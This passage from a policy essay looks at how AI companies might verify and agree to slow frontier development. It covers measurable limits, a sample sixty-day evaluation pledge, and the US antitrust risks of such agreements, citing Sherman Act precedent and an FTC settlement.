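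| Monitoring of chips | Export controls, but no international inspection | Better algorithms and the purpose of each computation |

A speed limit like the one Amodei proposes would need a measure of speed, and experts do not yet agree on one. METR and Anthropic had the same private data when they disputed whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, and they still found the answer close and uncertain. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a company that chose to slow down from one that got stuck. If a company's next model is six months late because the first attempt failed, the company can call the delay "pacing" and ask a rival to match it.

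A limit on particular actions would be easier to verify than a limit on progress. Companies could agree, for example, not to start a training run above a certain size, or not to use a new model for internal research until evaluators had spent sixty days testing it. An evaluator with access can check a date or the size of a run. Such limits are cruder, and a company could find ways round them, but its rivals would know whether it had broken one.

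### How competition law limits agreements

With these methods, Alder could publish a fairly precise pledge:

> Alder will give outside evaluators sixty days to test each new model before using it for research, if Birch and Cedar accept the same rule by 1 March. The same evaluators will work at all three companies and publish only whether each has kept the rule. If either rival rejects or breaks the rule, Alder may return to its normal schedule after thirty days' notice.

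Unlike most of the proposals made in 2026, this one has a clear trigger, an outside judge and a fallback, but it might break the law.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had to prevent competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that the association could not defend its rule by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. An agreement between Alder and Birch to delay their next models by six months could face the same objection.

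Shared safety standards are usually easier to defend because courts can weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. The regular meetings on standards under the White House accord therefore carry less legal risk than an agreement about release dates. Companies are also allowed to lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt competitors, so they can ask Congress for a limit on the pace of AI development that would be legally risky to agree on among themselves.

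Publishing a conditional offer instead of negotiating in private might not protect Alder from antitrust liability. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed coupon booklets for newspapers. Its chief executive had told investors on a call that Valassis would raise its prices, but would return to a price war if its only rival went after its customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. A public promise to slow down "if others do" has a similar form, although its purpose is very different and a court might take that into account.

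Irving's proposal has a legal advantage. A company may decide by itself to pause, and its rivals may each decide to do the same, because similar behaviour without an agreement does not break the Sherman Act. The advantage would shrink if the first company set detailed terms for its rivals to accept.

Some AI companies have asked for an exemption from competition rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Under a broad exemption, three leading companies that could legally agree to slow down might also agree, less publicly, to keep prices high or to adopt standards only they could afford. A narrow exemption could cover specific safety measures, expire after a year or two, and require officials to attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed.

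Companies could also hope that nobody will sue them. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the FTC in 2025, is a vice-chair of the White House task force that negotiated the December deadlines, so federal officials may be unwilling to challenge agreements they helped to arrange. But state attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and a later administration could take a different view. A law that imposed the same sixty-day test on every developer would remove the risk, because companies would no longer need an agreement with one another.
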